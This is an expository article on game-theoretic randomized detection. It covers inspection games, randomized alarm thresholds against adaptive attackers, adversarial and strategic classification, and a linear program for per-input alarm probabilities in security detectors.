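# Randomized detection rules against adaptive attackers, and what they cost when inputs have many features

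## How an attacker exploits a fixed alarm threshold

A randomized security detector sometimes raises an alarm on a given input and sometimes does not, with probabilities that the defender sets in advance. Most spam filters, network intrusion detection systems and fraud monitors instead apply a fixed rule, so an attacker can find the rule's boundary and stay inside it. The idea of randomizing detection comes from game theory. Analysts developed it in the 1960s for arms-control inspectors who could not check everything, nearly two decades before anyone built software to detect computer intrusions.

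### What a detector receives and decides

A detector receives one event at a time as a list of feature values, called the *input*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) gives several examples of features: the number of followers and retweets of a suspicious social media account, or the number of connections opened by a machine that may be scanning a network. An *alarm rule* assigns either "alarm" or "no alarm" to every possible input.

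Most inputs come from people who are not attacking anything. Dritsoula and colleagues treat these *normal inputs* as random draws from a distribution that does not change in response to the detector. This is reasonable because someone who has forgotten a password does not type more slowly when an administrator changes a setting. Attackers do respond to the detector, and much of what follows depends on this difference.

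A detector can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is an alarm on a normal input, and a *missed attack* is an attack that raises no alarm. To trade one error against the other, the defender usually reduces the input to a single number, the *score*, and sets the alarm to sound when the score reaches a chosen *threshold*. Suppose the score is the number of login attempts per second from one internet address. A threshold of 10 attempts per second might catch 60% of past attacks and flag 0.1% of normal inputs, while a threshold of 3 might catch 90% and flag 2%. Each threshold gives one point on the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of normal inputs flagged.

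The textbook choice weights each error by how bad it is and how often the detector has a chance to make it. The second factor matters a great deal because attacks are rare. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, whose logs record 100,000 events a day. Two of these events are intrusions, so the *base rate* is 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches both intrusions and flags only 1 normal event in 100,000, it produces about one false alarm a day, and two alarms in three are real. If it flags 1 normal event in 1,000, which still sounds very good, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms are real.

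The detection rate matters much less than the false-alarm rate. With the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real even if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions instead of all of them. Based on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson judged that most people would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false, although nobody had yet tested this in intrusion detection.

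By the same figures, lowering the threshold enough to raise both the false alarm rate and the detection rate by one percentage point would add about 1,000 false alarms a day at this installation and catch one more intrusion every 50 days. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least about 50,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. A defender will therefore tend to set the threshold high, which lets an attacker do a good deal without triggering an alarm.

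### Guessing passwords just under the limit

An *adaptive attacker* knows or learns how the detector works and chooses inputs accordingly. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, by Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, uses password guessing as its running example. The attacker tries one password after another to get into a server and has to decide how many to try per second. The defender has to decide how many login attempts per second justify a manual inspection, and blocks the attacker's address if the inspection confirms an attack. A high limit gives the attacker a good chance of guessing a password, while a low one makes the defender inspect many users who forgot theirs.

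With the limit set at 10 attempts per second, an attacker can send 9 per second and make 777,600 guesses a day without raising an alarm. The ROC curve showed a 60% detection rate at this threshold, but it was based on past attackers who had not adjusted to the threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is zero, and there are as many false alarms as before.

Lowering the limit to 3 cuts the attack by more than three quarters, to 2 guesses per second, or 172,800 a day. But it also produces twenty times as many false alarms, and the attacker still runs no risk, because the best attack against any fixed threshold is to stay just below it.

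Lisý and colleagues point out that when detection software is publicly available, an attacker may run a private copy and check an attack against it before launching it. Keeping the software secret does not fully prevent attackers from learning the limit. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the classifier perfectly, but they gave efficient methods for reverse engineering linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and demonstrated the methods on real spam data.

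The defender can instead draw the limit at random, so that 9 guesses per second sometimes triggers the alarm and sometimes doesn't. The attacker then has to risk detection or slow down. In tests on a real intrusion detection system, Lisý and colleagues found that this lowered the defender's expected cost, by up to 20% for some types of attack. The reasoning for randomizing is easiest to follow in a game where each side has only two choices.

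### A two-by-two inspection game

An inspector decides whether to inspect on a given day, and an *inspectee*, the party under inspection, decides whether to act legally or commit a violation. Neither knows the other's choice when deciding. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting, but an inspection stops any violation before it does damage. If a violation goes uninspected, the inspector loses 10 and the inspectee gains 2. If the inspector catches the inspectee, the inspectee loses 8. In each cell below, the inspector's payoff comes first.

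| | Inspectee acts legally | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −1, 0 | −1, −8 |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

In the login example, the inspection is an alarm followed by a manual check. The check wastes an analyst's time if the input is normal and stops the attack if the input comes from an attacker.

In this two-by-two game, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so a stable outcome requires randomizing. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee acts legally, and the inspector would then rather save the cost of inspecting. Once inspections stop, the inspectee violates, and the inspector wants to start again. Something similar happens with actual detectors. *A Network Security Classification Game* (Bao, Kreidl and Musacchio, 2012) studies a defender who must tell a spy from an ordinary spammer by watching which of two servers the intruder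 attacks. When the defender fixed the length of the watch in advance, the spy often did best by either attacking the valuable server every time or imitating the spammer as closely as possible. In many of the paper's numerical cases, no pair of unrandomized choices was stable. A defender who could decide when to stop watching based on the attacks so far often did reach a stable outcome without randomizing, so randomizing is not always necessary outside the two-by-two game.

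Acting legally gives the inspectee 0. If the inspector inspects with probability *p*, violating gives −8 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 − 10*p*. The two options are equal at *p* = 0.2, so the inspectee will certainly violate if *p* is lower and certainly act legally if it is higher.

If the inspectee violates with probability *q*, the inspector loses 10*q* on average by not inspecting. Inspecting loses 1 whether or not the inspectee violates, so the inspector is indifferent at *q* = 0.1. When the inspector inspects one day in five and the inspectee violates one day in ten, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. On average, the inspector then loses 1 per day and the inspectee gains nothing.

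The solution has an odd property, which holds in general for games of this shape. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the formulas. The inspection probability is

*p* = gain from an uninspected violation ÷ (that gain + loss from an inspected one) = 2 ÷ (2 + 8),

and every number in it belongs to the inspectee. The violation probability is

*q* = cost of a needless inspection ÷ (that cost + what an inspection saves when there is a violation) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9),

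and every number in it belongs to the inspector. Suppose a missed violation now costs the inspector 100 rather than 10. One would expect more inspections, but the inspector still inspects one day in five. What changes is the inspectee's behaviour: violations fall from one day in ten to one in a hundred. To bring the inspection probability down, one has to change what the inspectee stands to win or lose. Raising the penalty from 8 to 18, for example, halves it to 0.1. The reason is that each side's probabilities have only one job at the equilibrium, which is to keep the *other* side indifferent.

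### Committing to the probabilities

So far both sides have moved at once, but the inspector can do better by moving first. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other responds knowing what it is. von Stengel pictures the inspector with a "roulette wheel" that calls for an inspection with a probability the inspectee can verify. If the inspector sets this probability to 0.2, the inspectee is indifferent between violating and acting legally, and acts legally. Setting it to 0.21 breaks the tie, because a violation then loses the inspectee 0.1 on average. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 per day to about 0.2, all of it from inspections, and the inspectee is no worse off than before.

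This only works if the inspector cannot back out of the commitment. Once the inspectee is acting legally, each inspection wastes money, so an inspector who was free to skip it would do so, and the inspectee would expect that.

The inspectee knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. They gain nothing from knowing that the wheel calls for an inspection on 20% of days. If they knew which days, they would violate on the other 80% and gain 1.6 per day on average, while the inspector would lose 8.2. The defender can likewise publish a randomized detector's software and probabilities, and let an attacker study a private copy for as long as they like, provided that the live system makes its own draws and the attacker cannot predict them.

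A third way to choose a policy is *minimax*, which means picking the policy with the best worst case. The answer depends on whose payoffs the inspector considers. If the aim is to limit the inspectee's gain, the worst case at inspection probability *p* is the larger of 0 and 2 − 10*p*. This reaches 0 at *p* = 0.2, which is again the lowest inspection probability that leaves nothing to gain. If the inspector considers only their own losses, the worst case is a violation every day, with an average daily loss of 10 − 9*p*. The best protection is then to inspect every day, at a loss of 1, which is five times the committed inspector's loss. The extra loss protects against someone who violates even when inspection is certain and loses 8 each time, and few attackers behave like that. When one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss (a *zero-sum* game), the two calculations give the same policy.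 Dritsoula and colleagues argue that games between attackers and defenders are generally not zero-sum, and that defences built on that assumption are too pessimistic.

### From arms control to spam filters

The first inspection game was about treaties. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND memorandum, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Later authors often recast it as a customs problem. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes a version in which a smuggler has a number of days to make one illegal run, the inspector has fewer inspections than days, and the smuggler learns of each inspection as it happens.

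The smallest case has two days and one inspection. Suppose a successful run is worth 1 to the smuggler and getting caught is worth −1. The inspector should use the inspection on the first day with probability 1/3. A run on the first day then succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A smuggler who waits will run on the second day only if the inspector has already used the inspection, which happens one time in three, so waiting also gains 1/3 on average and neither day is better for the smuggler.

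In 1966, Michael Maschler added the idea of commitment by letting the inspector announce the inspection probabilities. He also dropped the zero-sum assumption, since even catching a violation means that the treaty has failed to deter. Under these two changes, the inspectee acts legally for as long as any inspections remain. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), presented inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, which is quite close to the detector's problem of telling attacks from normal inputs.

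A police force that cannot cover every place at all times tends to fall into patterns, and Pita, Jain and colleagues warned in *Deployed ARMOR protection* that adversaries can observe and exploit them. Their system, ARMOR, has randomized road checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007, according to their 2009 paper *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. It computes a Stackelberg solution, with the police as leader. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the Coast Guard have used related methods. They propose the same approach for auditing AI training data, where they think fixed filters encourage adversaries to craft inputs that fall below the detection threshold.

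*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) began with spam filters, which had worked well until spammers learned to insert harmless words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. The paper models the problem as a game in which each side adapts once. The filter's owner first builds it on the assumption that nobody is tampering with the mail. The spammer then finds the changes that get a message past the filter with the least effort, and makes them only if getting through is worth that effort. The main analysis ends with the owner computing the best filter against that spammer.

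In their experiments, the new filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one. But it is still a fixed rule, so a spammer who gets another turn can look for its boundary as before. Dritsoula and colleagues start from this limitation and look for a Nash equilibrium instead. Dalvi and colleagues had considered looking for one but left the question open, partly because the number of available actions is doubly exponential in the number of features.

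## Deciding whether to randomize the threshold

A random limit on login attempts produces extra false alarms whenever the limit drawn is strict. Randomizing is worthwhile if the attacker's response reduces the defender's losses by more than those false alarms add to them. Lisý and colleagues worked out this trade-off by treating the choice of threshold as a game.

### A game played with thresholds

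The defender and the attacker each pick a threshold, and the attacker launches the strongest attack that the attacker's threshold would let through. The attack succeeds if the defender's threshold is at least as high as the attacker's. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

A successful attack earns a reward that grows with its strength, such as the number of passwords tried per second. An alarm costs the attacker a fixed penalty, such as a blocked address. The attacker can also stay home and get 0. If *D*(*s*) is the probability that the defender's threshold is too low to let an attack of strength *s* through, that attack earns on average

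(1 − *D*(*s*)) × reward(*s*) − *D*(*s*) × penalty.

Some attackers in the model never adapt, and the ROC curve gives the share of them that each threshold catches. A threshold's *background cost* is the defender's cost from missing these attackers plus the cost from false alarms. The textbook method chooses the threshold that minimizes this cost. Adaptive attackers add a further cost each time they get through.

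In the login example, a limit of 10 attempts per second flagged 0.1% of normal inputs. Suppose a limit of 6 flags 1%, the attacker's reward is the number of guesses per second, and a blocked address counts as a loss of 2 on the same scale.

| Policy | Attacker's best rate | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Limit always 10 | 9 per second | 0.1% |
| Limit always 6 | 5 per second | 1% |
| Limit 10 with probability 0.6, limit 6 with probability 0.4 | 5 per second | 0.46% |

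Under the random policy, an attacker who makes 9 guesses per second earns 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 2 = 4.6 on average. An attacker who makes 5 guesses per second stays within both limits and always earns 5, so the attacker slows down. The defender faces the same weak attack as with a fixed limit of 6, but with fewer than half as many false alarms.

More generally, if the strong attack is worth *h* and the safe one *w*, the defender must use the strict limit with a probability of at least

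*q* = (*h* − *w*) ÷ (*h* + penalty),

which is 4/11, or about 0.36, in this case. As in the inspection game, only the attacker's payoffs enter the formula.

### What the experiments found

Lisý and colleagues took their ROC curves from an existing intrusion detection system. They set the attacker's reward between 0 and 10, the penalty at 2, and the weight on the false-alarm rate at 15, and they assumed equal numbers of adaptive and non-adaptive attackers. The defender could choose among 11 thresholds, ten spaced evenly by false-alarm rate and one that was the best fixed threshold.

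The closest analysis covered two detectors, one for password cracking and one for Skype "supernodes", machines that relay traffic for other users. For both, the Stackelberg policy cost the defender over 10% less than the best fixed threshold. Across 34 further ROC curves, it saved between 5% and 20%, averaging 15%. The Nash equilibrium saved between 0.5% and 14%, averaging 9%.

The best fixed threshold is a demanding baseline because it already accounts for adaptive attackers. For the two detectors, though, it did only slightly better than the textbook threshold, which ignores adaptation, so accounting for adaptation helped little when the defender had to pick a single threshold.

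Most of the saving came from weaker attacks. In the Stackelberg solution, the defender used a high threshold 54% of the time and lower ones otherwise, and the attacker used less than half the strength it used against the best fixed threshold. Stronger attacks risked being caught by the lower thresholds. With a penalty of 2 for being caught, an attack worth 10 that only the high threshold lets through earns about 0.54 × 10 − 0.46 × 2 = 4.5 on average, so the attacker does at least as well with a safe attack worth 4.5.

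The Nash equilibrium saves less because the defender has not committed to a strategy, so the attacker has to randomize too. In the experiments, the attacker spread attacks almost evenly over all the thresholds the defender used, including the high ones.

These savings depend on how heavily the model weights false alarms. The defender spent 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flags almost 80% of normal inputs. In Axelsson's installation, which has 100,000 events a day, that threshold alone would cause an average of nearly 11,000 false alarms a day. Where attacks are as rare as they are there, a defender could use such strict thresholds much less often, and the savings might well be smaller.

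### Two thresholds are often enough

Lisý and colleagues allowed the defender only two thresholds for a detector of horizontal scans, in which an attacker tries the same service on many machines. One was the best fixed threshold, and they varied the other. Randomizing between the two was enough to reduce the defender's losses substantially. Over much of the second threshold's range, the Nash and Stackelberg solutions used it with the same probability, so commitment mattered less than before.

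Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 20 lowered the defender's cost and let the defender use the second threshold less often. At penalties of 5 or more, the attacker gave up if the defender used the lowest threshold often enough.

More thresholds generally help, and Lisý and colleagues constructed a game in which no finite number is quite enough. Thresholds run from 0, which flags every input, to 1, which flags none. The background cost is 1 at threshold 0, falls to 0.5 at threshold 0.5, and then rises again. The defender loses 2 if an adaptive attack gets through, and so wants to deter attacks entirely. An attack at threshold *t* earns the attacker 1 + *t* if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The attacker therefore won't attack if the chance of an alarm is at least (1 + *t*) ÷ (2 + *t*), which rises smoothly from 1/2 to 3/5 as *t* goes from 0 to 0.5. To provide exactly this much deterrence,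 the defender has to randomize over every threshold between 0 and 0.5.

But the infinite spread gains very little over a mix of two thresholds. The only fixed threshold that deters the attacker is 0, which costs 1. Drawing threshold 0 with probability 0.6 and threshold 0.5 with probability 0.4 also deters the attacker, and costs 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. The infinite spread costs about 0.78. Lisý and colleagues proved more generally that a grid of thresholds comes close to the optimum if the defender's costs change little from one grid point to the next. They also showed that a defender never needs a threshold whose background cost alone exceeds the total cost of the best fixed threshold, which gives a quick way to shorten the list.

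### Two reasons to randomize

Besides keeping the attacker guessing, randomizing lets a defender reach a false-alarm rate that no fixed threshold gives, which is useful even if attackers never react. Suppose the analysts can handle false alarms on 1% of normal inputs, but the software offers only limits of 10 and 3. The limit of 10 flags 0.1% of normal inputs and catches 60% of past attacks, while the limit of 3 flags 2% and catches 90%. Using the limit of 3 at random about 47% of the time, and the limit of 10 otherwise, flags 1% and catches about 74%. Scott, Niranjan and Prager proved in *Realisable Classifiers* that random combinations of two classifiers can reach any point on the *convex hull* of the ROC points, the outer boundary formed by joining the best of them with straight lines.

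Tossing a coin between two limits is also the usual way to repair a dent in an ROC curve. Suppose the software does offer a limit of 6, which flags 1% of normal inputs but caught only 70% of past attacks. The coin toss between 10 and 3 catches 74% at the same false-alarm rate, so the textbook advice is to drop the limit of 6 and draw the curve without the dent. For this reason, machine learning researchers often assume that all ROC curves are *concave*, meaning free of such dents.

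Lisý and colleagues argue that the repair misstates the defender's losses when attackers respond. Against a fixed limit of 6, the attacker sends 5 guesses per second. Against the coin toss, the attacker's sensible rates are 9 and 2, and with a penalty of 2, the faster rate gives the attacker a higher payoff, about 0.53 × 9 − 0.47 × 2 = 3.8. Because the faster guesses get through only about half the time, the average number of undetected guesses hardly changes. But if harm grows faster than the rate of guessing, the repaired detector does worse than the fixed limit. Lisý and colleagues therefore left the dents in their curves, and knew of no earlier work that had made this point.

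The two uses also need different amounts of secrecy. A defender who only wants a 1% false-alarm rate can announce each draw in advance, but one who wants to be unpredictable has to hide the result, as with the inspector's roulette wheel. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the general reason, for a defender who chooses which network links to monitor. If the attacker sees the draw first, the defender's expected result is an average of the results of fixed choices, which cannot be better than the best of them.

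### When a fixed rule does at least as well

The same kind of averaging argument can apply even when the draw stays secret. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that for any randomized classifier with two possible outputs, some deterministic one does at least as well. This seems to contradict the 15% saving. They measure performance by *adversarial risk*, the error rate when an attacker can move each input to the worst spot within a limited distance.

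In the proof, the randomized policy becomes a random draw among fixed rules. Let *a*(*x*) be the alarm probability of input *x*. The detector draws a number *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and raises the alarm if *a*(*x*) is greater than *u*. Every input keeps its alarm probability, and each value of *u* gives one fixed rule. These rules are nested, so an input that passes one also passes every rule with a higher *u*.

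An attacker who can reach several inputs will choose the one with the lowest alarm probability. Because the rules are nested, this input passes every rule that any reachable input passes. Even an attacker who knew *u* could not do better. The policy's adversarial risk is therefore the average of the risks of the fixed rules, each facing its own best attack:

risk(policy) = average over *u* of risk(rule *u*) ≥ smallest risk(rule *u*).

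The equality holds whenever *a*(*x*) is continuous or takes finitely many values. In other cases the policy's risk is at least the average, so the conclusion still holds. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues let the attacker move normal inputs too, but the proof treats the two kinds of input separately, so it still works if the attacker cannot move normal inputs.

The attacker averages over the rules and then picks the best input. The key step in the proof reverses this order, which requires that picking the best input against each rule and then averaging give the same result. It does because adversarial risk counts every error as 1, so a slow password guesser who gets through counts as much as a fast one.

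When attacks differ in value, the two orders give different answers. Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between limits of 10 and 6, and there is no penalty. An attacker who saw the coin would send 9 guesses per second under the first limit and 5 under the second, for an average of 7. An attacker who cannot see it does best by sending 5, which guarantees 5, because sending 9 yields only 4.5 on average. Keeping the draw secret is therefore worth 2 to the defender. If every successful attack were worth 1 regardless of speed, secrecy would be worth nothing, because the attacker would send 5 and collect 1 whether or not they saw the coin.

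The swap can also fail when rewards are equal. In the game that needed infinitely many thresholds, every missed attack caused the defender the same loss, and randomizing still helped. Suppose that the attacker's reward there is also constant, at 1. The attacker then doesn't attack if the chance of an alarm is at least one half. The defender can draw threshold 0 half the time and threshold 0.5 otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.75, whereas the best fixed threshold still gives a loss of 1. Randomizing helps because failed attacks are penalized and the attacker can choose not to attack. An attacker who saw the draw would attack whenever the threshold was lax, but one who has to decide based on the average alarm probability never attacks. In the theorem, failed attacks carry no penalty, so the risk of an alarm doesn't deter the attacker.

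Penalizing the attacker for each change to an input has a similar effect. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) found that under such a penalty no pair of fixed strategies is stable, and that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture does better. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also finds that the defender's best policy is to choose randomly among threshold rules.

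### When the available rules are limited

The deterministic rule that matches a randomized policy may not be available to the defender. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points, one of which is positive and carries half the probability. No single straight line gets the adversarial risk below 1/3, but choosing between two particular lines by coin toss lowers it to 1/4. Randomizing helps because the attacker can push one of the negative points across either line but not across both at once. The paper calls this a "matching penny" configuration, after the game. In general, a mixture beats its best member if the advantage from such configurations is larger than the gap between its members' average risk and the best member's risk.

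In the four-point example, a fixed rule that labels a point positive only if both lines do makes no errors. A rule that labels a point positive if either line does has a risk of 1/2. The average of 0 and 1/2 is 1/4, which is the mixture's risk. A defender who can combine two detectors in the first way should try that before choosing between them at random.

Threshold rules on a single score never form a matching penny configuration, because an attack that stays under the strict limit also stays under the lax one. So randomizing over thresholds cannot beat the best fixed one if the attacker gains the same from every successful attack and loses nothing from a failed one. The theorem does not hold when there are three or more possible outputs. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a case with three classes in which every deterministic classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 2/3, while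 a mixture of six classifiers has a risk of 1/2.

### Choosing between two detectors

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, asked how often a defender with two classifiers should use each one. In their models, the best choice is nearly always to use each half the time or not to randomize, so the better classifier's share does not rise steadily with its accuracy.

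Using each of the two classifiers half the time is best against *targeted* attacks, in which the attacker crafts one input to fool one of the classifiers. The attack always works if the defender uses that classifier. If the defender uses the other one, it works only where the two agree. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which they disagree, and let the defender use the first classifier with probability *p*. An attack on the first succeeds with probability 1 − Δ + *p*Δ and an attack on the second with probability 1 − *p*Δ. The attacker picks whichever is more likely to succeed, so the defender does best with *p* = 1/2, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 1 − Δ/2. This result does not depend on how accurate the classifiers are.

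Using two accurate classifiers limits what the defender can gain from randomizing. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li saw the same tension in experiments on the Enron email collection, where they trained two spam filters on separate halves of the features and had a simulated attacker try to learn the combination from its decisions. Randomizing made this harder when the filters had little training data. With more data, the filters became more accurate and more alike, and randomizing helped less. An attacker who can find an input that fools both classifiers succeeds every time, whatever value of *p* the defender chooses.

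*Indiscriminate* attacks, such as bulk spam, affect a broad range of inputs without singling any out. Against these, the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier. The attack does about the same damage whichever classifier is in use, so switching to the less accurate one only adds errors. The main exception is when the defender randomizes to lure the attacker towards a classifier that is harder to tamper with.

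### When faking has a price

Researchers in *strategic classification* study people who alter their features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. Braverman and Garg (2020) showed in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that, for a single feature, a randomized rule can be more accurate than any fixed cutoff if applicants manipulate the feature, but never if they don't.

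In one of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100, applicants qualify at 50 or above, and an applicant gives up one third of the value of acceptance for each point gained. Their version lets everyone adjust their score, but suppose that only unqualified applicants do, just as attackers adapt and normal users don't, and that there is one applicant at each score. With a cutoff of 50, the applicants at 48 and 49 raise their scores and get in, which makes two errors. Raising the cutoff to 52 keeps them out but rejects the qualified applicants at 50 and 51, which also makes two errors. A randomized rule could instead accept a score of 49 with probability 1/3, a score of 50 with probability 2/3, and every higher score with certainty. Each extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most 1/3, so nobody gains by adjusting, and the expected number of errors falls to 2/3.

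*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extended the analysis to any number of features. It gives the exact condition under which choosing between two classifiers by a fair coin toss beats the best single classifier. The reduction in errors from mixing, summed over the two classifiers, must be larger than the sum of how far each falls short of the best single classifier when used alone.

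They trace the reduction to three kinds of behaviour. Some applicants can fool either classifier but not both, so they fool one and are accepted half the time. Others decide that a half chance of acceptance isn't worth the effort of fooling one classifier, and do nothing. A third group already passes one classifier without any changes and doesn't try to fool the other. Mixing therefore helps if two near-optimal classifiers are available and the people who change their behaviour are mostly unqualified. The second condition is easy to meet for an alarm system, since normal users do not react to the detector.

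Geary and Gouk tested this with pairs of decision trees on data about credit card fraud, consumer credit and house prices. Mixing raised accuracy by up to 13, 8 and 15 percentage points respectively, but only when faking was moderately difficult. The mixture and the single tree performed alike when faking was so hard that nobody tried it or so easy that everybody got through. Adding more trees gave little further benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy.

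They also compared randomizing with keeping a single tree secret. At first, secrecy worked at least as well as randomizing. In the fraud data, secrecy lost its advantage once applicants had pooled about 100 observed decisions. The mixture kept its advantage even though applicants knew exactly what it contained.

### A test to apply before randomizing

A defender with one score and a choice of thresholds can work through four questions.

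1. Do attackers adjust to the threshold? If they don't, the textbook threshold is best, and the only reason to randomize is to reach a false-alarm rate that no fixed threshold gives.
2. Would a stricter threshold leave attackers with less to gain, or does an alarm cost them something they could avoid by staying home? If neither is true, some fixed threshold does at least as well as any random one.
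3. Can attackers find out the result of the draw before they choose an attack? If they can, randomizing cannot beat the best fixed threshold.
4. Is the weaker attack worth the extra false alarms? Take the best fixed threshold and a stricter one, and calculate *q* from the formula above. Randomizing pays if *q* times the extra background cost of the stricter threshold is less than the harm saved when attackers switch to the weaker attack.

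In the login example, rounding *q* up to 0.4 makes the attacker choose the slower rate. With 100,000 normal inputs a day, a fixed limit of 10 produces 100 false alarms a day, and the random limit adds 360. It also cuts the attacker's guesses by 4 per second, or 345,600 a day. A fixed limit of 6 would stop the same number of guesses but add 900 false alarms a day.

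## How the number of alarm rules grows with the number of features

When the alarm depends on a single score, the defender has few rules to compare. Lisý and colleagues, for example, needed only 11 thresholds. A rule based on the features can decide separately for each input whether to raise the alarm, so as features are added, there are soon far too many possible rules to list.

### Counting inputs and alarm rules

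Suppose each feature is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a login comes from a new device. Each extra feature doubles the number of possible inputs, so *n* features give 2^*n* inputs. An alarm rule either flags or doesn't flag each of these inputs, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible rules. With one feature there are four: always raise the alarm, never raise it, raise it on "yes", or raise it on "no".

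| Yes-or-no features | Possible inputs | Possible alarm rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a number with 315,653 digits |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | a number with about 323 million digits |

Adding a feature doubles the number of inputs but squares the number of rules. Thirty features is not unusual. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) uses a public set of credit card payments that describes each payment with 30 numbers. Recording only whether each number is high or low would still allow over a billion different inputs.

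Dritsoula and colleagues start from every possible rule and work out which ones the defender should use. They do not limit the defender to rules of one convenient form, such as those that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. They object that standard methods like logistic regression fix the shape of the boundary between "alarm" and "no alarm" in advance, without regard to what the attacker wants.

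### One alarm probability for each input

Choosing at random among all the rules means assigning a probability to each one, which takes 1.8 × 10^308 probabilities for ten features. Most of this detail makes no difference to the attacker or the defender. For example, with two inputs, *x* and *y*, the defender could toss a coin between a rule that flags both and a rule that flags neither, or between a rule that flags only *x* and a rule that flags only *y*. Each input raises an alarm half the time under either policy, so an attacker who sends one input faces the same risk, and the average number of false alarms is the same.

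*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* uses this fact to shrink the problem. Let *a*(*x*) be the alarm probability of input *x*, *g*(*x*) what the attacker gains if it raises no alarm, and *l*(*x*) what the attacker loses if it does. Sending *x* then earns the attacker an average of

(1 − *a*(*x*)) × *g*(*x*) − *a*(*x*) × *l*(*x*),

whichever rules lie behind *a*(*x*). The expected cost of false alarms also depends only on the alarm probabilities. The defender can therefore choose 2^*n* alarm probabilities instead of a probability for each of 2^(2^*n*) rules. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, set up their game in this form from the start: the defender picks a probability of rejection for each possible input.

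The shortcut assumes that the defender makes a fresh draw for every input. If the defender reused a draw, an attacker could send both *x* and *y* under it. Both would get through half the time under the first policy, while exactly one would get through every time under the second.

The defender also needs a way to turn a list of alarm probabilities back into a random choice among rules. The nested rules from the proof by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues do this for any list. The defender draws one random number between 0 and 1, and the chosen rule raises an alarm on every input whose alarm probability exceeds that number. Suppose three inputs, A, B and C, have alarm probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

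| Number drawn | Chance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.2 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| From 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| From 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| 0.9 or above | 0.1 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

Input B raises an alarm in the top two rows, which have a total chance of 0.5, as required. The policy uses four of the eight possible rules. In general, it needs at most one more rule than there are inputs, so with ten features, which give 1,024 inputs, it needs at most 1,025 rules. The defender doesn't have to write these rules down, because when an input arrives, the detector can look up its alarm probability and draw at random whether to raise an alarm.

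### The full linear program

The defender now has to choose the alarm probabilities. The *gain cap*, *G*, is the most an attacker can expect to gain per attempt under a given policy. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers*, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains from an attack. The defender's expected loss per input is therefore *G* times the share of inputs that are attacks, plus the average loss from false alarms.

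Let *p* be the share of inputs that are attacks, *f*(*x*) the share of normal inputs that are equal to *x*, and *c*(*x*) the cost of a false alarm on *x*. The defender's problem is to choose *G* and all the *a*(*x*) so as to

minimize *p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × (sum over all *x* of *c*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) × *a*(*x*))

subject to

(1 − *a*(*x*)) × *g*(*x*) − *a*(*x*) × *l*(*x*) ≤ *G* for every *x*,

0 ≤ *a*(*x*) ≤ 1 for every *x*.

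The defender minimizes the combined losses from attacks and false alarms while ensuring that no input earns the attacker more than *G* on average. Lowering *G* reduces the losses from attacks but requires raising some alarm probabilities. The defender's problem is a *linear program* because the unknowns are only multiplied by known numbers and added. Standard software solves linear programs exactly, in time that grows as a power of their size.

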